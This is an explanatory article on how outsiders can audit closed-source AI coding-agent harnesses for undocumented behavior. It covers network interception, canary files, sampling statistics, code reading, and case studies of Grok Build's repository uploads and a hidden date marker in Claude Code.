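# Independent auditing of closed-source AI agent harnesses for undocumented behavior

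## What an agent harness does and what its documentation promises

An agent harness, or scaffold, is the software around an AI model that builds its prompts, runs its tools, keeps its memory and exchanges data with the vendor's servers. A model alone can only produce text, so it needs the harness to open files, run commands and edit code. The most widely used harnesses are coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. The client part of a harness runs on the user's machine, and the server part runs on the vendor's machines, where the user cannot inspect it.

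People who install a coding agent let it read their projects, and often let it run commands, mostly because they trust the vendor's documentation. In an independent audit, someone outside the vendor checks that documentation against what the software does. How much an outsider can check varies a lot between agents. Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?*, a July 2026 comparison of five popular coding agents, rates whether each can be verified from outside. Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build get a "partly", while Cursor and GitHub Copilot get a "no".

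### One request from start to finish

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes what the Codex client does when a programmer asks it to add a diagram to a project's README file. The client builds a request with three main fields: instructions, tools and input. The instructions field holds the system prompt, which is standing instructions that the harness or the vendor places before the user's words. Codex uses text that ships with the client unless the user points it to another file. The tools field describes each action the model may ask for, such as running a shell command or searching the web, plus any tools the user has plugged in. The input field starts with a note on which folders the model may write to and when it must ask permission. It then lists any project instructions the user keeps on disk, the current folder, and finally the programmer's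 sentence.

Claude Code works in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026), a single request contains the user's message, the system prompt, tool definitions, a file of project notes, the conversation so far and any files in context.

OpenAI's server turns the request into the prompt that the model reads. It sets the order of the opening items and adds a system message whose content only the server controls, so even a complete capture of the user's own traffic can miss part of the prompt. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, does more of this work where users can't see it. Users may supply their own API key for another company's model, but according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the request still passes through Cursor's servers because "final prompt building" happens there. The server side may also choose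 a different model from the one the user picked.

The model then answers with a message for the user or with a tool call, such as a request to print the README. The client runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model produces a plain message. File contents leave the machine as tool results, which Speedscale, a software company, observed when it recorded Claude Code's traffic. Users cannot read some of the data their own machines send. Codex returns the model's earlier reasoning to OpenAI in encrypted form, and when a conversation grows too long, the client replaces the history with a shorter list that contains another encrypted item.

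A harness can also send requests outside the main conversation. The programmer Mario Zechner recorded Claude Code's requests in 2025 and found calls to a smaller model that wrote conversation titles, generated the whimsical status messages on screen, and checked whether a shell command contained a hidden second command (Zechner, 2025, *cchistory*). A harness can also send telemetry, which is data about use, errors or the environment that a program reports to its vendor or to others. According to *Data usage*, a page in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, operational metrics go to Anthropic and error logs go to Sentry, an outside error-tracking service.

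Data also comes in through remote configuration, which means settings that the client fetches from the vendor's server and that change what an installed program does without an update. The usual form is the feature flag, an on-off switch that the vendor can flip for some or all users. Anthropic discloses that Claude Code uses these flags, and its *Environment variables* has a section on the features that stop working when a user turns off flag fetching. The standard installation of Claude Code also updates itself in the background. The vendor can therefore change how the program behaves during an audit through either an update or remote configuration, which leaves the file on disk unchanged.

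### Four kinds of claim

It helps to sort a vendor's promises by where the evidence for them would be.

Some of the documentation's claims concern what the client contains. Bolin writes that Codex's model-specific instructions live in its public source repository and that OpenAI bundles them into the client. Users can check this on their own disks, but they also have to establish that the installed program is the one OpenAI released. Hashes and digital signatures can help with this. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given file and that anyone can check with a matching public key. According to Anthropic's *Advanced setup*, the company publishes a list of hashes for each Claude Code release and, from version 2.1.89 onward, signs the list. If the hash of the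 installed program is on the signed list, the user knows that the file came from Anthropic unaltered, but the match doesn't show what the program does.

Other claims concern what data leaves the machine, and the evidence for them is in the network traffic. Anthropic promises that its logging of operational metrics "does not include any code or file paths". This promise covers only the metrics. Prompts and model outputs still leave the machine, and a user who files a report with the feedback command sends the full conversation, including code. Anthropic also offers a setting that turns off all "non-essential traffic", but Claude Code still sends a website's name to Anthropic for a safety check before fetching a page, unless the user turns off that check with a separate setting.

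Promises about which instructions and which model the server uses are harder to test, because the evidence is on the vendor's machines at the time of the request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, automated classifiers check every request to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, including files and web results that the user never typed. If they flag an offensive cybersecurity task, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic promises a notice and a label naming the model that answered, in Claude Code as elsewhere. OpenAI earlier described a similar arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, whose riskier traffic went to GPT-5.2. When OpenAI wrote *Cyber Safety*, only a test version of the Codex client displayed a message about the switch, and the other clients were to follow within days. In both cases, the vendor tells the user which model answered, and nothing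 on the user's machine confirms it.

The last group concerns what happens to the data afterwards. Anthropic keeps Claude Code data from consumer accounts for 30 days, or for five years if the user allows training on it. Business customers can arrange "zero data retention", but if a session is flagged for a policy violation, Anthropic's *Zero data retention* still allows the company to keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. If the user lets Cursor index a project, it uploads the code in small chunks and promises that the plain text will no longer exist once it has processed the request. Users cannot check promises like this from their own machines.

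### Four forms of undocumented behavior

Undocumented behavior is anything the harness does that its documentation omits or contradicts. Some forms are harder to establish than others.

Omission is harder to prove than it sounds, because it means searching everything a vendor has published. Speedscale's capture of Claude Code showed detailed logs going to Datadog, a monitoring company. Anthropic's data usage page does not mention Datadog, and neither does an earlier version, *Data policies*, which names two other services, Sentry and Statsig. But Anthropic may well name Datadog elsewhere, such as in a list of subcontractors. In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, the pseudonymous researcher cereblab (2026) found that xAI was uploading users' whole code repositories, and made the narrower claim that the install script and quickstart materials did not describe the uploads.

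An auditor can show that a harness contradicts its documentation only if the documentation is precise enough to be proved false. After the Grok Build affair, the company said that when users disabled data upload, "this choice was respected" (quoted in Willison, 2026). But cereblab had turned off a setting named "Improve the model" and found that the upload still happened. Whether the two accounts conflict depends on which setting the company meant, since "Improve the model" arguably controls training rather than uploading. Such vague wording makes a vendor's claim hard to disprove, whether or not the vendor intended that.

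Dormant code sits in the client and does nothing until the vendor turns it on. Hunterbrook's *Datadog's Big New Customer*, written for investors, reports that Claude Code contains a Datadog integration and that a feature flag decides whether a given user sends data through it. If this is the integration behind Speedscale's capture, the flag was on for at least one machine. In Grok Build, the same mechanism turned code off. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) noted that uploads appeared to stop without users installing an update, and Arize, citing follow-up coverage, adds that the upload code stayed in the program behind a server flag. Dormant code matters to an auditor because a description of the client's behavior may hold only until the vendor changes a flag. Vendors could still reasonably leave code that never runs out of their documentation,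 since half-built features are normal in any large program.

Drift is a gap that opens when a harness changes after someone has described it accurately. Zechner compared the prompts sent by every Claude Code release from 1.0.0 to 1.0.67. Over those releases, Anthropic stopped inserting a snapshot of the project's file structure and dropped an instruction that the model explain non-trivial shell commands before running them. By August 2025, an accurate description of version 1.0.0 was out of date on both points. Zechner had to run each version and record what it sent, because the client fills in parts of the prompt as it runs and reading the program file would not have been enough.

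Documentation also changes over time. Anthropic previously wrote on its page that data "is not encrypted at rest", meaning while in storage. It now writes that its own service encrypts its disks. An outsider cannot tell from the two versions alone whether Anthropic changed its practice or corrected its description.

### Why "never" is harder than "does"

Many of the promises users care about most are negative, such as that metrics contain no code and that business data isn't used for training. One good observation is enough to show that a harness does something. If an auditor plants a unique string in a file and the string appears in outgoing traffic, the file's contents left the machine, even if every other run is clean. But a claim that the harness never does this covers every version, account type, setting, server flag and route out of the machine, including those nobody tested.

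cereblab's own work contains a good illustration. An early look at Grok Build with a tool that measured one process's network traffic showed less than a megabyte going out, and cereblab concluded that the large uploads were failing. That was wrong. A separate process handled the uploads, and some of the data went straight to Google's storage addresses, which the measurement did not cover. A fuller capture overturned the conclusion and cereblab retracted it.

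Running more sessions makes an auditor less likely to miss a behavior, but only up to a point. If a behavior occurs at random in a share *p* of sessions, the chance that *n* sessions all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a *p* of 1 percent and 300 sessions, that chance is just under 5 percent. An auditor who sees nothing in 300 sessions can therefore say, with about 95 percent confidence, that the behavior occurs in fewer than 1 session in 100. (As a rule of thumb, the upper limit at this confidence level is about 3/*n*.) But the calculation assumes that the auditor's sessions are a fair sample of everyone's. That assumption fails if the vendor uses remote configuration to switch a behavior on only for one country or type of account, because sessions outside that group will never show it. The auditor can therefore report only an upper limit on how often the behavior occurs under the conditions tested,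 and should list the client version, dates, account type and settings.

### Careless, concealing or compromised

The same discrepancy can have quite different causes, and they call for different evidence.

The vendor may only be careless. In January 2026, Data Leverage's *The Coding Agent Data Deal* found no major coding agent that let consumers delete a single transcript from the vendor's servers, and no clear explanation of how the general privacy policies applied to these tools. The essay attributes the gaps mainly to the fast pace of development but says some of the arrangement may be deliberate. If the vendor is only careless, the auditor can compare each version's documentation with its behavior and ask the vendor about any differences. The vendor's answers, logs and change records are usable evidence because nobody has a reason to falsify them.

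If the vendor is hiding something, that material loses most of its value. The auditor then needs observations that the vendor did not arrange and cannot recognize as a test, made from ordinary accounts on ordinary projects. Software can detect some kinds of monitoring. For example, the Claude Code client that Zechner took apart in 2025 contained a function that checks for a debugger, a tool for stepping through a running program. Such checks are common in commercial software and are weak evidence of anything. Proving intent is harder still and usually requires internal documents. Willison had seen no official explanation of why Grok Build uploaded so much, and traffic captures cannot show the reason.

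A vendor can also ship undocumented behavior without knowing it. If an intruder alters the program inside the vendor's build system, the source code is clean, and the staff wrote the documentation in good faith and answer questions truthfully. The signature is also valid if the tampering came before the signing, because a signed list like Anthropic's would then contain the hash of the altered file. An auditor would have to compare the shipped program with its source or observe the undocumented behavior while the program runs.

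An auditor who first finds an unexplained upload usually cannot tell whether the vendor is careless, compromised or concealing something. Reporting it privately to the vendor is right in the first two cases, but a vendor that is concealing something could use the time to switch the behavior off from the server. An auditor can guard against that by securing the evidence first, as cereblab did by publishing hashes of both the Grok Build client and the captured files.

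## Capturing what the client sends over the network

The client runs on the auditor's machine, so the auditor can place a recording proxy between the client and the vendor's servers and read most of what the client sends. This makes promises about outgoing data among the easiest to test. The proxy software is free, and it took only one researcher to expose the Grok Build uploads.

### How interception works

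Clients encrypt their traffic with TLS, the protocol browsers use for secure websites. Before the client sends its data, the server presents a certificate, a signed file that ties a public key to a domain name. The client accepts the certificate if a certificate authority on the machine's trusted list signed it. Someone who only listens in on the network has no such certificate and learns only which server the client contacts, when, and how many bytes pass.

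The machine's owner can change its list of trusted signers. In TLS interception, the auditor runs a proxy (a program that relays traffic) and adds the proxy's certificate authority to that list. When the client tries to reach the vendor, the proxy responds instead with a certificate it has just made for the vendor's domain. The client accepts this certificate and encrypts its request to the proxy. The proxy decrypts the request, saves a copy and forwards it to the real server over a second encrypted connection. Replies come back the same way. The free program mitmproxy does all of this.

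The auditor also has to make sure that no traffic bypasses the proxy. The simplest way to send traffic through the proxy is to set an environment variable, as cereblab did with Grok Build, but programs can ignore it. In *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, a study for the network security company Chaser Systems, Pye found that some components of coding editors ignored proxy settings, sometimes including the agent itself. Pye therefore ran each client alone in a sandbox whose only route to the internet was through the proxy. This also ensured that everything in the log came from the client and not from another program on the laptop.

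A session can produce hundreds of requests, so auditors plant unique strings, known as canaries, in files to trace data back to its source. In one test project, cereblab put a marker in every file, including a fake API key and password in a secrets file. Every cloud agent sends the files it reads, so a canary is useful in a file that the agent has no reason to open.

The auditor adds up the bytes sent to each server and to each path on that server. These totals can reveal data that a search for canaries would miss, for example because the client compressed it. The paths matter because some vendors use the same few domains for everything. Cursor does, so Pye had to compare its traffic path by path.

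To test a privacy setting, the auditor runs the same task twice from the same clean state, once with the setting on and once with it off. Everything else has to stay the same, which is easy to get wrong. In a comment on cereblab's report, a user called wetlink wrote that Grok Build ignored two settings in its configuration file. But environment variables on wetlink's machine had overridden the file, so the test never exercised those settings. Both settings worked in a clean environment, and wetlink posted a correction.

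### The Grok Build uploads

Grok Build is the coding agent of xAI, which also uses the name SpaceXAI. cereblab tested version 0.2.93 on a Mac with an ordinary consumer login and found that it sent two separate streams of data, one to the model and the other to a storage service.

The model stream carried the files the agent had read. One request of about 48 KB contained the fake API key and password verbatim, and a second copy went into a session archive bound for storage. Agents have to send what they read, but Grok Build had not masked the secrets. cereblab cautions that the fake values did not look like real keys, so Grok Build might still filter real ones.

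To measure the storage stream, cereblab filled a repository with 12 GB of random data that the agent never read. Random data does not compress, so the bytes sent approximate how much of the repository left the machine. The model stream carried 192 KB in five requests, while the storage stream carried 5.10 GiB and was still running when cereblab stopped recording. Nearly all of the storage traffic was in 73 chunks of about 75 MB. The uploads continued after the account hit its usage limit and the model stopped responding.

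By cereblab's count, the storage stream was about 27,800 times the size of the model stream. Axios put the ratio at about 26,000, probably because it treated 5.10 GiB as 5.1 billion bytes instead of 5.48 billion.

The files the agent had read could not account for so much data, but the volume alone does not show which other files were sent. cereblab therefore planted a marker in one file of a real project and told the agent to reply "OK" and open nothing. Grok Build still uploaded a git bundle, a single file that packs a repository with its history. cereblab captured the bundle and rebuilt the whole project from it, including the unread file and its marker. The test gave the same result on a second, unrelated repository.

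The git history matters because it keeps passwords that developers committed and later deleted. The Hacker News, a security news site, advised users to replace every credential that Grok Build could have sent, including deleted ones. It also wrote that the bundle excluded files that git was set to ignore and that had never been committed. That follows from how git bundles work, but cereblab had not tested it. Ignored files could still be sent in the model stream if the agent read them.

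The "Improve the model" setting was off during the first bundle test, and the server's settings response still listed trace uploads as enabled. cereblab concluded that Grok Build uploads the repository "the same way" with the setting on or off, which is a slightly stronger claim than the tests support. The run at default settings used the 12 GB repository and a free account, while the run with the setting off used a small project and a paid account. Because of these differences, comparing the runs can't show whether the setting changed anything about the upload. But the upload in the second run shows that turning the setting off did not stop uploads.

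cereblab also published a list of what the captures did not prove. They did not show that xAI trained on the code, or that a 12 GB upload would ever finish. cereblab had kept no logs from the smaller test repositories, and had lost the log of a 3 GB test in which the client sent data straight to Google's storage servers. Nor had cereblab tried every combination of account and settings, or read all of xAI's documentation. TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* quotes xAI marketing that promised "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session". If xAI wrote that, the captures flatly contradict it. TNW does not say where the line appeared, though, so I​t is hard to give it much weight.

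Besides the mistaken conclusion that the uploads were failing, which rested on a single process's traffic, cereblab retracted an error in the opposite direction. An early draft took the emptying of Grok Build's upload queue, a folder on disk, as proof that the data had left the machine, but the queue also empties when the client gives up and discards the data. The proxy was better evidence because it recorded the requests and the server's replies.

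wetlink confirmed part of the finding on a second machine, using a client with the same hash. The local log listed 339 queued uploads from four repositories, and in one session the "repository" was the user's entire home directory. A queued upload may never complete, so this is weaker evidence than a capture. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, cites another user who reported seeing Grok Build upload SSH keys, a password manager's database and personal photos from a home directory.

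### The server-side switch

The sources agree on the main dates. cereblab published the findings on Sunday, July 12, 2026, according to TNW and Slashdot's *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week*. The Hacker News reports that the same 0.2.93 program stopped uploading on Monday, July 13. cereblab repeated the test six times and recorded no storage uploads. The server's settings response now had the flag `disable_codebase_upload` set to true and listed trace uploads as off. The developer Peter Dedene found the same flag on another account. Gergely reports in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* that Wes Eklund, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division who was tracking the uploads, also saw them stop. None of these reports gives the hour of the change, and the company had not confirmed that it reached every account.

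The program file, its hash and its version number had not changed, but a capture from Sunday could contain a whole repository, while one from the same test on Monday evening could contain none of it. Someone who first tried to reproduce cereblab's result on Tuesday might have reported in good faith that it was false. An auditor should therefore keep a copy of the settings that the server returned during each run. According to an analysis cited by The Hacker News, the upload code was still in version 0.2.99, so the company can reverse the change.

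Users who do not want to rely on the server can set the same flag in their own configuration file. wetlink found that this blocked repository uploads even when other settings forced them on. Updates could change what the flag does, so wetlink also published a canary test to rerun after each one.

The company directed users to a different control, the `/privacy` command, which it said turns off data retention and deletes data already synced. cereblab tested the command through the proxy and found that it did not change what the client sent. Accounts of this test differ. Arize describes a retention flag for the whole account and adds that session traces kept uploading in full. CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026), a Chinese trade report, quotes cereblab as calling it a per-session switch. Arize's version also seems to conflict with the server's listing of trace uploads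 as off, unless cereblab ran the test before the server setting changed or the traces took another route. Both accounts say the server flag, not `/privacy`, stopped the repository uploads.

On Monday the company said that it never retains code from customers with zero-data-retention agreements, and Musk promised to delete everything that users had already uploaded. Musk also wrote that keeping some data helps with debugging, which is the closest these reports come to an explanation. Gergely objects that a project's history and secrets are no use for debugging, but guesses that a few engineers who wanted to make debugging easier probably caused the affair.

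On July 15 the company released Grok Build's source code. In an accompanying statement quoted by Slashdot, it said that it had switched off retention by default from July 12 and that users had always been able to disable uploads in the client. The second claim may be literally true. wetlink found two working settings for telemetry and trace uploads in the configuration guide that ships with Grok Build. A user who had studied the guide could have turned off the session traces, although wetlink lists a separate setting for the repository uploads. Probably few users did so, because the obvious setting to try was "Improve the model".

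### Captures of other clients

Grok Build looks like an exception so far. The Hacker News reports that Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle in cereblab's comparison tests. Google's Gemini CLI sent none while idle, but it hit a usage quota before finishing a realistic task.

*Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (The Stochastic Parrot, October 2026) reports a newer test of the same kind, run three times each on Claude Code 2.1.270, Codex 0.147.0 and Gemini CLI 0.55.1, with canaries in four places. No request contained a canary or any sign of a git bundle. The outlet is machine-run and lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as its judge, an awkward choice for a test that includes an Anthropic product. The outlet limits its claim to one prompt, one machine and default settings.

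Pye's study is older but covers more agents and more kinds of data. Between July and September 2025, Pye tested Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, the editor Zed and JetBrains' agent Junie. Pye gave each agent the same small Flappy Bird game and the same instructions, which included adding a leaderboard, uploading a test report to a public website and reading a file of cloud credentials. Where the settings allowed, Pye ran each agent once with telemetry off, once with it on, and once with it on but the telemetry addresses blocked.

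Turning telemetry off did not always stop it. Copilot still contacted three telemetry addresses. Requests to two of them carried only a client identifier and version details, both in the headers, but traffic to the third seemed unaffected by the setting. Zed sent one report if the user turned telemetry off during the first launch, because telemetry was on until then. Pye found no telemetry setting in Cursor and saw no difference in telemetry between its Privacy Mode and the default. Cursor uploaded project files in both.

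With telemetry on, Claude Code sent almost a thousand telemetry requests, 2.4 MB in all, while Junie sent six large batches in half an hour. Blocking the telemetry addresses changed the agents' behavior but did not break any of them. Gemini CLI tried to send about 150 times as much telemetry as before, apparently because it kept retrying. An auditor who blocks an address and then counts the attempts could badly overestimate what the client normally sends.

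Chaser Systems sells a firewall that can block these addresses, so it has an interest in finding traffic worth blocking. However, Pye published the instructions, client versions and sample requests, so anyone could have repeated the tests at the time. The age of the tests is a bigger problem. In 2025, Codex contacted only `api.openai.com`, apart from sites that the task required. In October 2026, The Stochastic Parrot recorded it sending about 400 KB of metrics, with no file content, to a different OpenAI address, so Pye's list of where Codex connects was out of date.

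Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) used the same method in *Big Help or Big Brother?* to test ten AI browser extensions that answer questions about the page the user is viewing. They ran 200 experiments, testing each extension on 20 websites, half of them public and half behind a login. They started each experiment with a fresh browser profile and, where possible, a new account, then asked the extension to summarize the page and answer a follow-up question.

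Some extensions sent the full page to the vendor. One of them, Merlin, also collected what users typed into forms, including a Social Security number on a US tax website. Merlin sent users' questions to Google Analytics, and three extensions shared user and chat identifiers with Google's analytics services. Vekaria and colleagues list Merlin's data disclosures as covering personally identifiable information and location but not website content. A Social Security number is arguably personally identifiable information, but the medical records that Merlin also collected are harder to place in either disclosed category.

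Vekaria and colleagues also questioned the assistants, because a network capture cannot show what a vendor infers from the data. They gave each assistant hints that the user was a rich millennial man from Southern California who liked horses. They then asked yes-or-no questions about those traits, and used sessions without the hints as a control. When the hints came through web searches, four of the ten assistants showed that they had picked up all five traits. The answers are indirect evidence of what the vendors infer.

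### How much a clean run is worth

The Stochastic Parrot's nine clean runs raise the question of how many would be enough. The rule of thumb that the 95 percent upper limit is about 3/*n* comes from finding the share *p* of sessions at which *n* runs would all miss the behavior just 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Lowering the limit from 1 percent to 0.1 percent therefore takes 3,000 clean runs instead of 300.

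The shortcut fails for a handful of runs, where the exact formula is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For three runs, it gives an upper limit of 63 percent, so three clean runs of Claude Code are compatible with an upload in more than half of all such sessions. Pooling all nine runs would lower the limit to 28 percent, but only on the odd assumption that three companies' programs upload at the same rate.

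In the published captures, Grok Build's upload looks like a routine part of a session, and three runs would almost certainly catch a behavior like that. But three clean runs would be weak evidence against a behavior that occurs in one session out of ten. The formula gives 39 percent for cereblab's six clean retests, but the changed server flag explains why the uploads stopped, so the case does not depend on the number of retests.

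The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose a vendor turns on an upload for a random 10 percent of accounts. An auditor with one account has a 90 percent chance of being outside that group, and running 300 sessions doesn't help, because they all share the same flag. To show that the flag affects fewer than 1 percent of accounts, the auditor would need about 300 accounts.

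More runs don't help if none of them contains the behavior's trigger. Suppose the behavior occurs with probability *r* when some condition holds and never otherwise, and the condition holds in a share *q* of the auditor's runs. The chance that all *n* runs miss the behavior is (1 − *qr*)ⁿ. If *q* is zero, this chance is 1 whatever *r* and *n* are, so the runs provide no evidence about how often the behavior occurs for users who do meet the condition.

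How a client uploads data can depend on something as ordinary as the size of the repository. Grok Build sent everything in a single request at 64 MB, used dozens of small chunks at 600 MB, and sent parts directly to Google at 3 GB. An auditor who tested only small projects would have missed the direct transfers.

Auditors can vary the conditions, but each one they vary multiplies the number of runs. Three account types, four countries and two settings make 24 combinations, or 7,200 runs at 300 each. Even those cover only the conditions the auditor thought of. Reading the client's code can suggest others, at least when the client rather than the server checks the condition.

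### What the proxy misses

Some clients pin certificates, meaning they accept only a certificate or signer that their developers chose in advance, regardless of which ones the machine trusts. Such a client rejects the proxy's certificate, the connection fails, and the auditor learns little more than which server the client tried to reach. Pinning has not been much of an obstacle with coding agents so far. Grok Build did not pin against cereblab's proxy, and Pye got all seven agents to accept a certificate after a lot of trial and error. But a vendor could add pinning in any update and would have a good security reason to do so. The auditor might then have to modify the client, and would no longer be testing quite the program that users run. Even without pinning, Pye had to turn off a newer version of the web protocol in Cursor before the interception worked, so those captures show Cursor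 in a configuration that most users don't have.

Clients that ignore proxy settings mainly undermine findings that nothing was sent. cereblab relied on an environment variable to direct traffic through the proxy, but this doesn't weaken the finding that Grok Build uploaded repositories, because the uploads appear in the log. If the log had been empty, uploads might still have bypassed the proxy. Showing that a client sends nothing requires something like Pye's sandbox, where traffic can leave only through the proxy.

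Even a complete capture may be unreadable. Cursor sends its data in Protobuf, a compact binary format, and seemed to encode some of it a second time. Pye could read some file contents and paths, but much of the rest was garbled. Compression can also hide a canary from a text search. Git compresses the files inside a bundle, so a plain text search of the captured upload would probably have missed cereblab's marker, which was found only after the repository was rebuilt. The Stochastic Parrot searched for the signature of a git bundle as well as for its canaries, which covers this case but not a client that encrypts its data before sending it.

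If the client does encrypt the data itself, the auditor can see only the byte counts. The same is true of the model's earlier reasoning in Codex, which OpenAI's servers encrypt and the client only passes back. To test whether the client uploads whole repositories, the auditor can give it a small repository and then a large one full of random data, and check whether the outgoing volume grows with the size. This test would miss a stolen password, because a few dozen bytes are too few to distinguish from the normal variation between runs.

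The auditor may also read a request in full and miss its significance. For example, Claude Code's date marker looks harmless in a capture, and the auditor has to read the client's code to see why it matters.

A proxy can't record what happens to data after it reaches the vendor. cereblab could show that xAI's server accepted the repositories. Axios listed what remained unclear, including how long the company had stored the data, whether anyone had looked at it, and how customers could check that it was gone. When cereblab updated its report on July 14, xAI had not confirmed that the deletion was complete. Deletion would not have made the exposed passwords and keys safe again, so their owners had good reason to replace them either way.

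## Reading the client program, and the law on doing so

A network capture records only what the client did during the test, but the program file also contains code that didn't run and the conditions that would trigger it. An auditor who reads that code can find behavior that no test triggered, without opening hundreds of accounts or buying a laptop in another country.

### From a shipped file to readable code

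Many coding agents have clients written in JavaScript, which ships as text. Before a release, the vendor usually runs the source through a bundler, which joins many files and outside libraries into one, and a minifier, which strips comments and line breaks and shortens names, so a descriptive function name may become `Crt`. The logic is still there, but there is a lot of code to read. *CASHEWS* (2026), a study of how AI models detect malicious packages, notes that a bundle can run to several megabytes, with only a small fraction being the package's own code.

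Auditors often begin by extracting strings, meaning every readable run of characters in the file. Web addresses, setting names, error messages and prompts usually survive minification intact because the program uses them as they are. Searching for an unfamiliar domain then leads to the code that contacts it. This works on Claude Code even though Anthropic has moved it from a plain JavaScript package to a native executable, because the executable still contains the JavaScript. *Intercepting Prompt Injection at the Syscall Level*, from jedi.be, describes discovering the move when it broke an experiment.

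A formatter restores the line breaks and indentation. The original names are gone, so the auditor works out what each function does and then renames it.

Some vendors also obfuscate their code, for example by storing strings in encoded form. The tool in *From Obfuscated to Obvious* (2025) analyzes the structure of such code, runs parts of it to recover hidden content, and uses a language model to suggest readable names. It cannot handle encrypted code, code written for a custom interpreter, or code whose decryption depends on values that exist only at run time.

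Comparing successive versions narrows the search to what changed. A minifier may assign new short names in each release, which fills a plain text comparison with meaningless differences, so it often helps to compare only the strings or the prompts. A talk by Zechner (2025), *I was 40+ years old when Claude hacked itself*, shows from one such comparison that Anthropic had deleted an instruction to clean up temporary test files, apparently because the model was deleting too much. *Claude Code: Anatomy of a Misfeature* (Alders, 2026) traces a more serious change to version 2.1.198, in which Claude Code began waiting 60 seconds after asking the user a question and then carrying on without an answer. Anthropic documented the timer only afterwards.

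Native code is harder to read because the compiler discards names, types and comments when it turns source code into machine instructions. A disassembler lists the instructions, and a decompiler reconstructs something that resembles source code. *SoK: AI-Augmented Binary Reversing* (2026), a survey of 246 papers, notes that the discarded information is permanently lost and that the same source can produce very different machine code depending on the compiler and its settings.

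### The date marker in Claude Code

On June 30, 2026, a pseudonymous developer published a find that almost any capture would have missed. Thereallo, in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, showed that version 2.1.196 could alter the sentence in the system prompt that gives the date. The alterations encoded facts about the user's setup in punctuation. (Steganography means hiding data inside something that looks ordinary.)

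The code first reads `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, a setting that sends Claude Code's requests to another address, such as a company gateway or a reseller. If the user hasn't set it, or has set it to Anthropic's own address, the date stays normal. Otherwise the code checks whether the computer's time zone is Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, whether the hostname in the custom address belongs to a domain on a built-in list, and whether that hostname contains one of eleven keywords, such as `deepseek` or `zhipu`. Most of the keywords are names of Chinese AI labs and their services.

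A Chinese time zone changes the hyphens in the date to slashes. The two hostname checks together choose the apostrophe in "Today's":

| Hostname | Apostrophe |
|---|---|
| No match | Ordinary straight apostrophe |
| Listed domain only | U+2019, right single quotation mark |
| Keyword only | U+02BC, modifier letter apostrophe |
| Listed domain and keyword | U+02B9, modifier letter prime |

The four apostrophes and two date separators can be combined in eight ways, which is enough to encode three bits. Suppose a user in Shanghai sets the address to `api.moonshot.ai`. The domain `moonshot.ai` is on the list and the hostname contains the keyword `moonshot`, so the date has slashes and the apostrophe is U+02B9. Few people would notice this apostrophe in most programming fonts, but it takes up two bytes in the raw request instead of one.

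Anthropic had also encoded the two lists. It first combined each character with the number 91 using XOR, an operation that flips chosen bits. The letters "cn" have the codes 99 and 110, which XOR with 91 turns into 56 and 53, the codes for "85". A second XOR with 91 restores the original letters. Anthropic then wrote the result in base64, a common way to represent arbitrary data as text. A string search for `deepseek` will therefore not find the list, but anyone who finds the function can decode it, because the function contains the key.

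The decoded domain list includes resellers, proxy services, and large companies such as Baidu and Alibaba. It also contains the bare entry `cn`. The code matches any hostname that ends in a listed domain, so this entry covers every address under China's national domain.

Some press accounts misreported what triggered the signal. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese time zone set it off. In the published code, a user in Shanghai with the standard address sends a normal date, while a user in Berlin who connects through a listed reseller sends a marked one.

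The trigger also explains why traffic captures would have missed the marker. An auditor who intercepts TLS does not change the API address, so the code stops at its first check in every session. If the auditor instead points `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` at a recording proxy, the code continues to the other checks, but a proxy on the auditor's own laptop is unlikely to have a listed hostname. Thereallo's machine had no custom address, so it would have sent a normal date too. An auditor who knows the conditions can set them and look for the altered characters.

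Thereallo published the program's hash and noted that Anthropic had signed it. *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (2026) traces the allegation to Reddit. It also describes a separate GitHub report that examined versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196 and concluded that the mechanism was real.

Anthropic did not dispute the finding. AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026) quotes an employee who called the marker "an experiment we launched in March" and said it was meant to stop abuse by unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. 屠's *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* (2026) identifies the employee as Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code. Shihipar added that the team had since introduced stronger measures, had been planning to remove the marker for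 a while, and would take it out in the July 1 release. Clubic's *Du code secret et des marqueurs cachés, voilà comment Anthropic protège Claude* (2026) dates the code to April and reports that no release notes mentioned it. A week after the disclosure, Malwarebytes noted that Anthropic had still not published a detailed account.

Thereallo thought the aim was reasonable but objected to the secrecy. Anthropic could have sent the same information in a documented telemetry field and mentioned it in the release notes. However, a reseller that relays users' requests can delete a labeled field but has to pass on the prompt, so a signal hidden in the prompt gets through until someone discovers it. Thereallo argues that any serious adversary could change the hostname or patch the client, so the signal would mostly identify ordinary developers with unusual setups. That seems too dismissive, since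 the signal apparently went unnoticed for about three months. Still, Anthropic could have made its documentation accurate by disclosing that Claude Code checks for unauthorized gateways, without saying how.

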